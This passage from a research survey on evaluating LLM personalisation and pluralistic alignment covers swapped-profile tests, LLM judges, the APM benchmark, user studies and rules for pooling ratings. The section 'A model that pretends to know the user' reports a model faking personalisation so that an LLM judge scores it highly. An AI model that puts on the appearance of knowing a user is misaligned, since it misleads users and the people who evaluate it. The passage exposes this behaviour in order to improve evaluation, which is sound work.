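The developer should average the swaps in both directions, because a profile can also change how strict the judge is. If the judge took 2 points off everything it scored for Ben, Ana's answer would drop from 8 to 5 after the swap and Ben's would rise from 6 to 7, but the average drop would still be 1.

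A large drop in score under the wrong profile doesn't prove a large benefit from the right one. An answer that begins "Since you teach chemistry" will look absurd under most other profiles. If the wrong profile lowered the score from 8 to 3, the drop would be 5 points, but the right user would still gain only 3 points over the generic answer's 5. The other 2 points measure the harm of using someone else's profile, which should never happen in normal use. The developer therefore needs the scores for the right profile, the wrong profile and the generic answer.

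When each user's correct output is on record, a tester can instead give the system another user's history and see whether its accuracy falls. *PRIME* (2025) reports such a test, with replacement users who ranged from very similar to very different. Every measure fell, which the paper takes as confirmation that the system had captured personal preferences. But a fall shows only that the system uses the history, and the wrong history might lower accuracy for several reasons.

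### What else a swap changes

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) separated some of those reasons in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*. They trained a small adapter that lets a Qwen model use six of a person's past articles when it sorts a new article into one of 15 news categories. They then replaced the six articles in several ways.

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
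| Other people's articles, matched for category and content | 78.4% |
| None, using a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, using the model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Swapping in a random user's history lowered the score by 10.1 percentage points, but using the user's own history raised it only 2.3 points above that of a model trained to work without one. Most of the drop came from the random history pushing the model towards wrong answers. Removing the history only at test time also exaggerated the benefit, at 4.8 points, because that model had learned to rely on having one.

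Much of the drop also came from a change of topic. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, without any text, the gap between the user's own labels and a random user's was 86% as large as with full articles. A person's usual topics are real information that a news service could reasonably use, but matching them doesn't show that a system has learned anything subtler, such as the person's taste.

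The results were weaker still for new users. When the researchers trained on half the users and tested on the other half, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. For users in the training data, the advantage was 3.2 points. Other systems may do better, since the histories were short and the model had only 3 billion parameters. But a test that includes only users from the training data can hide poor personalisation for new ones.

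Developers who look beyond the average for the users who benefit most may only be finding the lucky ones. In this experiment, a tenth of the users accounted for about half of the total effect of swapping histories, but the concentration was almost the same when the researchers redrew every user's results at random from a common pool. Each user had only about five test articles, so luck alone could make a few people appear to benefit far more than the rest.

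Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar series of swaps on six LaMP tasks in *Less Is Personal*. Replacing the whole profile with another user's lowered their combined quality score only from 100 to 98.0. The log-probability that the model assigned to the user's real output was a more sensitive measure. Compared with having no profile, the user's own records raised it by 0.041 per token, records from other users on similar subjects by 0.024, and a completely swapped profile by only 0.005. More than half of the benefit therefore came from having relevant examples, regardless of who wrote them.

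A profile can also change a system's output without changing what it recommends. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) studied a model that reads a written profile and predicts how the user would rate a film. Across 25 profiles and 24 films, the profile accounted for almost half the variation in predicted ratings, but mostly by raising or lowering all of a user's ratings together. Only 4–16% of the variation, depending on how much information the model had about the films, came from particular combinations of profile and film. This part corresponds to the 1 personal point in Ana and Ben's table, and only this part can change which film comes first from one profile to another.

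When Mamie and van den Bergh rewrote a profile to favour crime films instead of romances, the model's predicted ratings for crime, romance and action films all rose by about the same amount. Then, for each of 200 users, they mixed one item the user had liked with 99 the user had never tried. With full descriptions, the model ranked the liked item no better than chance, while a simple popularity ranking put it above about 70% of the others. They blame training the model to predict ratings rather than the use of written profiles.

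### A model that pretends to know the user

Without a record of the right output, a swap test depends on a judge, and some judges reward the mere appearance of personalisation. For *APM* (2026), Spohn, Girrbach and Akata told a Qwen model to answer 100 prompts as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about anyone. They asked an LLM judge how well each answer suited a persona that the Qwen model had never seen. The pretending answers scored 1.78 on average and the model's ordinary answers 0.81. (The paper describes the scale as 1 to 10, so an average of 0.81 should be impossible, and the exact values may not be reliable.)

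The effect was much larger when the judge had no persona to check against. It then scored answers from the model that only pretended to personalise at 8.89 for personalisation and ordinary answers at 1.90, even though it rated the pretending model's answers lower for overall quality, at 6.46 against 8.06. A developer can run this check in an afternoon. If a personalised system scores barely higher than a model that only pretends, its score is little evidence of how well it knows its users.

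### Preferences drawn at random

Spohn and colleagues designed the Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) benchmark so that neither pretence nor good writing earns points on average. Each simulated user has one of ten traits that shows in their prompts, such as enthusiasm or anxiety, and a hidden preference about one of ten answer styles, such as wanting persuasive or casual answers. A random table links traits to preferences. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers, and in the next they might dislike casual ones.

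Let a_i be 1 if a user has trait i, −1 if they have its opposite and 0 if neither applies. The table's entry C_ji determines how trait i affects the user's liking for style j. The judge never scores personalisation as such. It only scores how strongly an answer y shows each style, written J_j(y), and the total reward is

r = Σ_j Σ_i C_ji · a_i · J_j(y)

The signs in the table are random, so every entry averages zero over many tables. The table is also independent of the users, the prompts and the answers of a model that doesn't personalise. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so each term in the sum becomes

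average of (C_ji · a_i · J_j(y)) = average of C_ji × average of (a_i · J_j(y)) = 0

Every term averages zero, and so does the total. For example, suppose a generic answer to an enthusiastic user scores 8 for persuasiveness. The user likes persuasion in half the tables that link enthusiasm to persuasiveness, so the answer earns 8 points, and dislikes it in the other half, so the answer loses 8. If the judge overrated persuasiveness and gave the answer a 9, the gains and losses would still average zero. A single table can favour a generic model by chance, so the researchers used ten.

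The three personalisation methods tested could all learn from simulated users' scores during training, but in the test they had only two earlier prompts from each of the 1,000 new users.

- Routing trains a small classifier to read the earlier prompts and choose one instruction, such as "be persuasive" or "avoid being persuasive".
- Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and shows the model either examples of answers they liked and disliked or a summary of their preferences.
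- Soft prompting converts the earlier prompts into a list of numbers and places it before the question, where it acts like extra words.

The table shows each method's ratio of wins to losses against a generic answer, with the average score gain in brackets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 (+0.01) | 1.04 (+0.02) |
| Retrieval with examples | 0.99 (+0.01) | 1.17 (+0.22) |
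| Retrieval with summaries | 0.98 (−0.02) | 1.16 (+0.26) |
| Soft prompting | 1.00 (−0.01) | Not tested |
| Routing | 1.40 (+0.65) | 1.79 (+1.11) |
| Routing with the correct instruction supplied | 1.64 (+1.00) | 2.88 (+1.93) |

Routing worked best with both models. With Qwen, it had 1.79 wins per loss, which is 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Supplying the correct instruction raised this to 74%, so working out what the user wanted was much of the difficulty. Routing also improved with more evidence about each user, reaching 2.21 wins per loss with four earlier prompts instead of two.

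Retrieval helped only with the larger model. Spohn and colleagues suggest that Llama couldn't make good use of the information it received. They attribute the failure of soft prompting partly to the text encoder, which represented the subject of a prompt much better than its style.

Personalising by routing with Qwen also lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 14.1 points on a test of age stereotypes. The paper calls such losses generally small, but few developers would accept drops this large for a better tone.

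### The cost of arbitrary preferences

A random table removes real regularities along with stereotypes. An anxious person may well want a gentle answer more often than other people, and a good assistant can act on that guess from the first message. In APM, the guess is as likely to be wrong as right.

The proof applies to any system that has had no feedback under the current table, even one that reads a user's history closely. The history shows the user's traits, but only feedback reveals what those traits imply about the user's preferences in that run. A model that had learned from pooled ratings how people tend to differ would therefore score zero on average, however well it had learned this. APM can show whether a method learns unfamiliar preferences from feedback, but not how well a system serves people whose preferences are partly predictable.

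A developer could rerun the benchmark with a table based on what real people with each trait say they prefer. The difference between the two results would show how much the system gains from common associations.

### Checking LLM judges against the people they represent

The controls so far can expose a misleading score, but none shows that a judge chooses what the user would choose. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) was an early test of this, comparing four language models' guesses with the recorded choices of real people. The models received a description of each person and two options, so random guessing would be right half the time.

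GPT-4, the most accurate on average, was right 73% of the time on chatbot answers from PRISM, 64% on opinion surveys and 59% on people's written reactions to upsetting news. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but the correct option there often stated the trait mentioned in the description.

The study also asked the models how certain they were. On PRISM, GPT-4 expressed high certainty in only 120 of 991 cases and was right in 91% of them. Some of these cases may have been easy for reasons unrelated to the person. When GPT-4 was told only a person's religion, it was still right in 88% of its high-certainty cases. The researchers explain that one of the two PRISM answers is often clearly better, whoever is choosing.

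Outside annotators predicted people's survey answers about as well as GPT-4 did. On 300 questions, the majority view of three annotators matched the person's real answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. A judge can therefore agree well with outside annotators and still be poor at predicting what the user wants.

Later studies with newer models found similar problems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes an experiment on ChatGPT memories in which an LLM judge that could read the user's memories correctly predicted 59.6% of strong preferences. Existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Neither result was much better than the 55.0% from always choosing the answer without memories. The automatic judges chose answers with memories far more often than users did, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated the value of memory. A judge can't be expected to reach 100%,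 though, because participants who repeated some of their judgments chose the same side only 68% of the time, and only 59% when their first preference had been slight.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested personalised answers based on real people's chatbot conversations. Human annotators considered the answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges widely rated them as better. The annotators weren't the people who had held the conversations, so this study too relies on outsiders' judgments. It also suggests that agreement among models is a weak check, because the models agreed strongly with one another about which facts about a user mattered for a given prompt but picked 20–40% more facts than the annotators did.

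Very high agreement therefore needs careful interpretation. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.945 between two LLM judges' rankings of models. This shows that the ranking depends little on which of the two judges is used, but both could misjudge what users like in the same way. For Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues found that a judge and human annotators preferred the same answer in 97.5% of pairs. Both the judge and the annotators checked answers against a written list of what the person wanted, which is much easier than predicting which answer the person would choose.

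### Asking users about a finished system

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports, first with simulated users and then with real ones. The tool infers a profile from papers that a researcher selects, proposes ways to tailor the report, and carries out those the researcher approves.

For the simulated test, the team grouped published papers by first author and treated each group as a user. An LLM judge chose the tool's tailored proposals over generic ones 91–95% of the time. In an early trial with five computer science students, however, the students liked both kinds about equally often. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference between their preferences and the judge's choices is large.

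The team then held 90-minute interviews with 21 computer science researchers, who used the tool on their own questions during the sessions. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what they saw. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed. Some profiles took a claim from one or two papers and applied it to all of a researcher's work. Some proposals were so narrow that they would have left out useful material, and some reports were too vague to be informative.

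Balepur and colleagues tested whether a judge could have caught these errors. They gave four language models a definition of each error, six examples and the same information the researchers had seen. The test included two satisfactory outputs for every unsatisfactory one, so always predicting "satisfied" would have been right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that. A judge trained on many such complaints might succeed, but the team would still have needed interviews to learn what to train it on.

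The 73% figure doesn't measure the benefit of personalisation, because the main interviews had no generic version for comparison. The users had also edited their profiles and chosen among the proposals before they saw a report. Interviews are best for finding problems. To measure a gain, a developer also needs a blind comparison.

Studies of real end users are rare. The team looked at 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and found only two that included such studies.

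### Testing the product that people use

A developer may also be testing something different from what users see. Most benchmarks send each question to a stateless model, which has no memory of earlier conversations. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared this setup with users' own accounts by asking 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste in 13 prompts and copy back the answers.

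The logged-in accounts gave much more varied recommendations than the stateless models. When asked to suggest companies, the stateless models named Tesla 93% of the time and the logged-in accounts 35%. The logged-in accounts' answers to two medical exam questions also varied more, although the researchers had picked questions on which even the stateless models were inconsistent.

They also simulated users by adding a written profile or old conversations to the prompt. On 514 exam questions, the best and worst scores among ten simulated users differed by about as much as the scores of the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard (3.7 percentage points). For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user got a lower score than any stateless run. A developer who tests only the stateless model could therefore miss the lower accuracy that many users experience.

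Some of the variation may not come from personalisation. A chat app may add its own instructions or use a person's location, and the study had no logged-in accounts with memory switched off for comparison. The simulated profiles produced even more varied recommendations than the real accounts did, so they are not yet a faithful substitute. The study shows that answers change from account to account, but personalisation also means that the answers suit the user, and Wang and colleagues didn't ask whether users liked their recommendations.

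### What per-person ratings make possible

Datasets that record who made each choice let a tester check a system against real preferences without recruiting anyone. One such dataset, PRISM, contains about 8,000 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with a profile of each person. The tester can hide some of a person's choices, show the system the rest and see whether it predicts the hidden ones. The tester can then repeat this with another participant's history and with no history. This is a swapped-profile test that uses the person's real choices instead of a judge's score.

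*HyperTrace* (2026) describes two further checks on recorded choices. The first tests whether a newly written answer resembles the answer the person chose more than the ones they rejected. The second compares the system's summary of the person with evidence such as their survey responses. Both are less direct than predicting a choice because they rely on a measure of similarity and an LLM evaluator. The new answer might also resemble the chosen one in ways the person didn't care about.

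In Community Alignment, several people judged the same answers, so a model can be tested more strictly by scoring it only on pairs where they disagreed. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs, agreeing on 70 and choosing opposite answers on 30. A model that ignores who is choosing could predict all 140 choices on the first 70 pairs. On the other 30, it must get one person right and the other wrong, which adds 30 correct predictions. Its accuracy would be 170 out of 200, or 85%, without any personalisation. On the 30 disputed pairs alone, it would score 50%, so any higher score must come from information about the person. PRISM has no such shared pairs, so it can't support this test.

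Both datasets can show that a method doesn't work. When Eldagla and colleagues tested personal reward weights on them, they found none of the benefit that earlier tests on simulated users had suggested. But neither dataset can show whether someone would like an answer they never saw, or whether they would still make the same choice today. A developer also can't assume that the people in the data resemble the product's users.

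### What a credible report should contain

Anyone who claims that a system personalises well should report:

- who judged the answers, whether the users themselves, outside annotators or a language model;
- scores for generic answers from a comparable model that was built to work without user information;
- scores with the profiles of random users and of similar users, averaged in both directions;
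- the score of a model that only pretends to know the user, if an LLM judge does the scoring;
- results for people who weren't in the training data, with the number of test questions per person;
- how often the judge predicts real users' choices, compared with a guess that ignores the user and with the users' own consistency when asked again;
- a blind comparison in which users judge personalised and generic answers to their own questions, including ties and questions where personalisation made little difference;
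- changes in factual accuracy, sycophancy and stereotyping, measured in the version that people actually use.

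## What these measurements show about pluralistic alignment

Whether giving each user a better answer counts as pluralistic alignment depends on what a system should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals, and most methods that test personalisation without users' own ratings address only one of them.

### Three kinds of pluralism

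Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

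The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. Three simple models could each meet one goal and miss the other two.

| What the model does | Presents the range | Adopts a perspective | Matches the population |
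|---|---|---|---|
| Explains all three positions, whatever perspective the user requests | Yes | No | No |
| Argues from any requested perspective, but otherwise always recommends broad expansion | No | Yes | No |
| Picks one position at random with 50/30/20 odds and ignores requests | No | No | Yes |

Matching a population's preferences can even conflict with serving its members. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats. A policy that gives direct answers 60% of the time matches the population exactly, but people get the kind of answer they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving the direct answer would satisfy 60%.

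Each goal also has its own risks. Presenting every view can make weak positions seem as well supported as strong ones. Adopting perspectives requires someone to decide which ones are acceptable, and defining groups broadly can lead to stereotypes. Matching a population's opinions means repeating harmful ones as often as people hold them.

Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training usually made models' answers less similar to those of human populations. They compared how models and people answered international survey questions, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions match. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. These models are old and, as in the earlier tests of steerability, the results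 don't isolate the effect of pooled ratings.

Pooled training does not necessarily work against all three goals. If raters like answers that cover several views, a shared reward model can learn to favour such answers, although people's preference for assertive answers may hinder this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to present multiple perspectives.

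### What the indirect tests measure

Most of the stand-in methods give a system a description of one person, or that person's writing or records, and check whether its answer suits that person. They therefore test steerable pluralism, with the user's perspective as the target.

| Method | Goal it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Persona given to an LLM judge | Adopting a perspective |
| Randomly assigned preferences | Adopting a perspective |
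| A user's texts, rubrics or behaviour logs | Adopting one person's perspective |
| Votes on similar prompts | Adopting the average taste of people who send such prompts |
| Blend of reward models | Adopting a simulated user's perspective |
| Set of rewards calibrated to vote shares | Matching a population |
| Checking whether users with opposing politics see the strongest arguments on both sides | Presenting the range |

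The simulated users from the blend of reward models were compared with opinion surveys. That comparison assessed the simulated population, not the answers of the system under test, so it doesn't make the blend a test of distributional pluralism as well.

Even for steerable pluralism, a change in the answer is not enough. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring whether a description moves the model towards the real views of the people described:

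improvement = distance before the description − distance after it

One suitable distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. Suppose residents with limited mobility divide 20/50/30 over the three positions on car-free streets, and a model given no description of the resident divides 50/30/20, a distance of 0.3. When the model is told that the resident has limited mobility, it switches to 0/20/80, and the distance grows to 0.5. The improvement is −0.2, so the model responded strongly to the description but now represents the group worse.

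Researchers disagree about whether personalisation counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* treats it as a kind of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani consider it a related but separate problem, because predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population. The classification matters less than what a developer claims from the results. Good results for 50 users support a claim about people like those 50, but not about views none of them holds.

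### When the test omits the same views as the model

Language models often write the personas, answer as them and judge the results. If those models were trained on pooled ratings that favoured majority tastes, the simulated users may share the tested system's blind spots. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) cites several studies in which RLHF narrowed the range of models' answers or moved them towards majority views.

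Suppose a fifth of a city's residents want to keep the current car access to streets that might become car-free. A developer uses a model to generate 100 fictional residents with opinions on the issue, and none of them holds that view. A system that presents only the other two positions will cover every view in the test while ignoring a fifth of the real city. Generating another 1,000 residents with the same model may not add the missing view.

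There is good evidence that simulated populations have such gaps. According to research summarised in *Population Fidelity* (2026), language models can come close to a population's average answers but lose much of the variation around them. Their answers also lean towards dominant views and understate the differences within smaller groups. These errors vary arbitrarily between models and topics, so a developer can't apply one standard correction. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on two sets of real survey data. Given people's demographics, none of the models predicted individuals' answers better than the strongest baseline without a language model.

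Simulated users can also behave differently from real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that they were more polite and asked more questions, and that tests using them gave inaccurate estimates of how well AI agents served real people. *SAGE* (2025), which introduces a tool for simulating users, acknowledges that such tools may represent majority groups more faithfully than minorities.

The circularity is only partial. Models can often express a minority view when a prompt states it, so a developer who knows about the view can add it to the test. Randomly assigned preferences don't depend on which views a model treats as typical, and a user's own texts and recorded choices come from a real person. But recorded choices can still omit views, because raters can choose only among the answers they see. If every answer supports some expansion of car-free streets, a resident who opposes expansion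 can't pick one that matches their view.

A developer can check for this by asking real people an open question before generating any answers or personas, then counting how many of their positions appear in the test. The sample should be large enough to include uncommon views, and the developer should say which population it represents.

### Losses behind an average gain

Suppose personalisation raises satisfaction by 5 points for 90% of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 10%. The average over all users rises by 2.5 points, but if both groups count equally, the average falls by 7.5 points, and the worst-served group loses 20. Whether personalisation looks like a success therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

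Errors can also cancel completely. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50/50 split. Its total variation distance from the whole population is 0, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

Real users' ratings can hide losses in the same way as indirect tests. Reporting results by group helps if the groups are large enough. With 25 people making one comparison each, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a 60% win rate could easily be chance. Simulated users make it easy to enlarge a small group, but they add no information about the real group. If the personas are stereotypes, the group's score only measures how well the system serves the stereotype.

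### What a simulated person cannot do

Coyne describes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment, or they can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. They can also have authority, which gives designers a reason to follow the raters' judgments even when the designers disagree. An expert's rating counts as evidence because the expert is likely to be right, but authority depends on who the raters are. Coyne argues that raters gain it if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by their judgments, rather like a small legislature.

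A simulated person can easily serve as an extension of the developer. If a developer wants short answers, a persona that rewards short answers applies the developer's own standard. It can also provide evidence about people's preferences, to the extent that tests against real people confirm its accuracy. But it can't have authority. Nobody selected it from the public, and the real people it resembles may not know it exists. It has no stake in the outcome, and it can't withdraw its consent or object that the developer has misdescribed it.

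People may also form their views while being asked about them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) points out that current methods test models against settled views, although people's preferences can change. A resident might change position on car-free streets after hearing from a shopkeeper. A persona's answers may change too, but the developer can't tell from that whether the resident has been persuaded.

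How much authority matters depends on the question. Coyne would usually let designers decide a model's style, consult experts on drug doses and survey the community about what is offensive. Authority matters most for political controversies, including whether a model should take a stance on them or decline to answer. Researchers therefore don't need a public mandate to run a simulated test of whether beginners get simpler explanations, but they do need one if they claim their test settles how a model should handle abortion.

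Coyne warns against presenting annotators in one role as if they filled another. The InstructGPT team tended to reject annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if annotators are extending the researchers' judgment, but it would undermine a claim that they represent the public. A company that made such a claim could appear to share responsibility for choices that were its own.

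AI feedback can still be part of a process that has authority. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public choose written principles, and a language model applies them when it compares answers. On Coyne's account, the model then extends the judgments of the people who chose the principles.

### How raters and pooling rules shape a model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on who rates its training data and how developers combine the ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Most of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs had about three raters, and raters differed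 in 85% of cases.

Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, Black participants rated answers 44% higher than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These figures come from a regression for ordered categories, so they are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in points on the rating scale.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional-awareness score by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035.

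The pooling rule had a larger effect. The table shows how much toxicity changed compared with the untrained models.

| How the developers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Kept only one rater's judgment | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. It also leaves about three times as many ratings as a single label per pair, which could explain part of the gain. But averaging leaves only one label per pair and did almost as well, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain all of it. Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. When the researchers trained for both lower toxicity and higher emotional awareness, DPO reduced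 toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. Their results support keeping disagreement in the data, but lower toxicity doesn't show that a model serves the people who disagreed. Each trained model still has one policy for everyone, and a single judge's standard determines its score. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores may reflect some groups' idea of emotional awareness more than others'. Conservative and Black participants might have preferred the models trained on their own ratings, which GPT-4o-mini scored lower, but they would have to be asked.

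A group's ratings also can't replace an individual's, because agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study covered only two countries and one broad topic.

### Three positions on whom a model should serve

One position is that a model should adapt to each individual. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that models already adapt to a few people, which they call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In OpenAI's WebGPT project, five contractors supplied half of the ratings. Tailoring models to individuals could help people whose dialects, disabilities or customs the default behaviour ignores. For example, when asked what a wedding looks like, WebGPT gave priority to Western customs.

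However, users may not endorse on reflection what they choose in the moment. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn of dependency, loss of privacy, profiling, and polarisation if users mostly hear views they already agree with. To support this position, researchers would need to follow real users over time, see whether they still value the tailoring, and measure how it affects their understanding of people who disagree with them. Scoring single answers for a simulated user can't provide that evidence.

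Others would keep one policy for everyone and combine people's preferences fairly. This avoids collecting personal profiles, and everyone can inspect and dispute the same behaviour. The difficulty is choosing what counts as fair. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that combine people's utilities u:

w = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, w is the ordinary average, and at α = 1 it is the geometric mean. As α grows, the worst-off person counts for more. Suppose one policy gives nine people a utility of 0.9 and a tenth person 0.1, while another gives the nine 0.7 and the tenth 0.6. The first policy scores higher at α = 0 (0.82 to 0.69), but the second scores higher at α = 2 (0.69 to 0.50). No experiment can determine the right α, because choosing it is a value judgement about how much the majority should give up for the minority.

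*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared several such rules using a small Gemma model and international survey data, with each country as a group. Its adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly. In one ranking task, this rule had the highest average score (0.61, against 0.58 for simple averaging), but the worst-served country scored slightly higher with simple averaging (0.47 against 0.45). The scores came from models trained to predict each country's answers, not from people judging the final model. To defend a shared policy, a developer needs to know how strongly people care about the outcome, which pooled comparisons don't measure, and whether those who lose out accept the rule.

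The third position allows tailoring within limits. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one:

- The model's provider blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence.
- The provider, or a company that builds on the model, may add its own restrictions and requirements. It could require several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis, for example.
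- Users decide the rest, such as tone, length and reading level.

This arrangement can combine different kinds of pluralism. For example, a user could have the cannabis debate explained in simple language but couldn't remove one side of it. The arrangement's weakness is that companies control the middle tier, which covers many of the most contested questions. Kirk and colleagues accept that companies will draw these limits differently, and that business interests will influence some of them. To set its own limits, the public would need a process with the kind of authority Coyne describes.

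Simulated users can help test whether such a limit holds when someone tries to get around it. To show that the limit is legitimate, a developer needs evidence that a representative group of people, including those whose requests it would block, had a real say in setting it.
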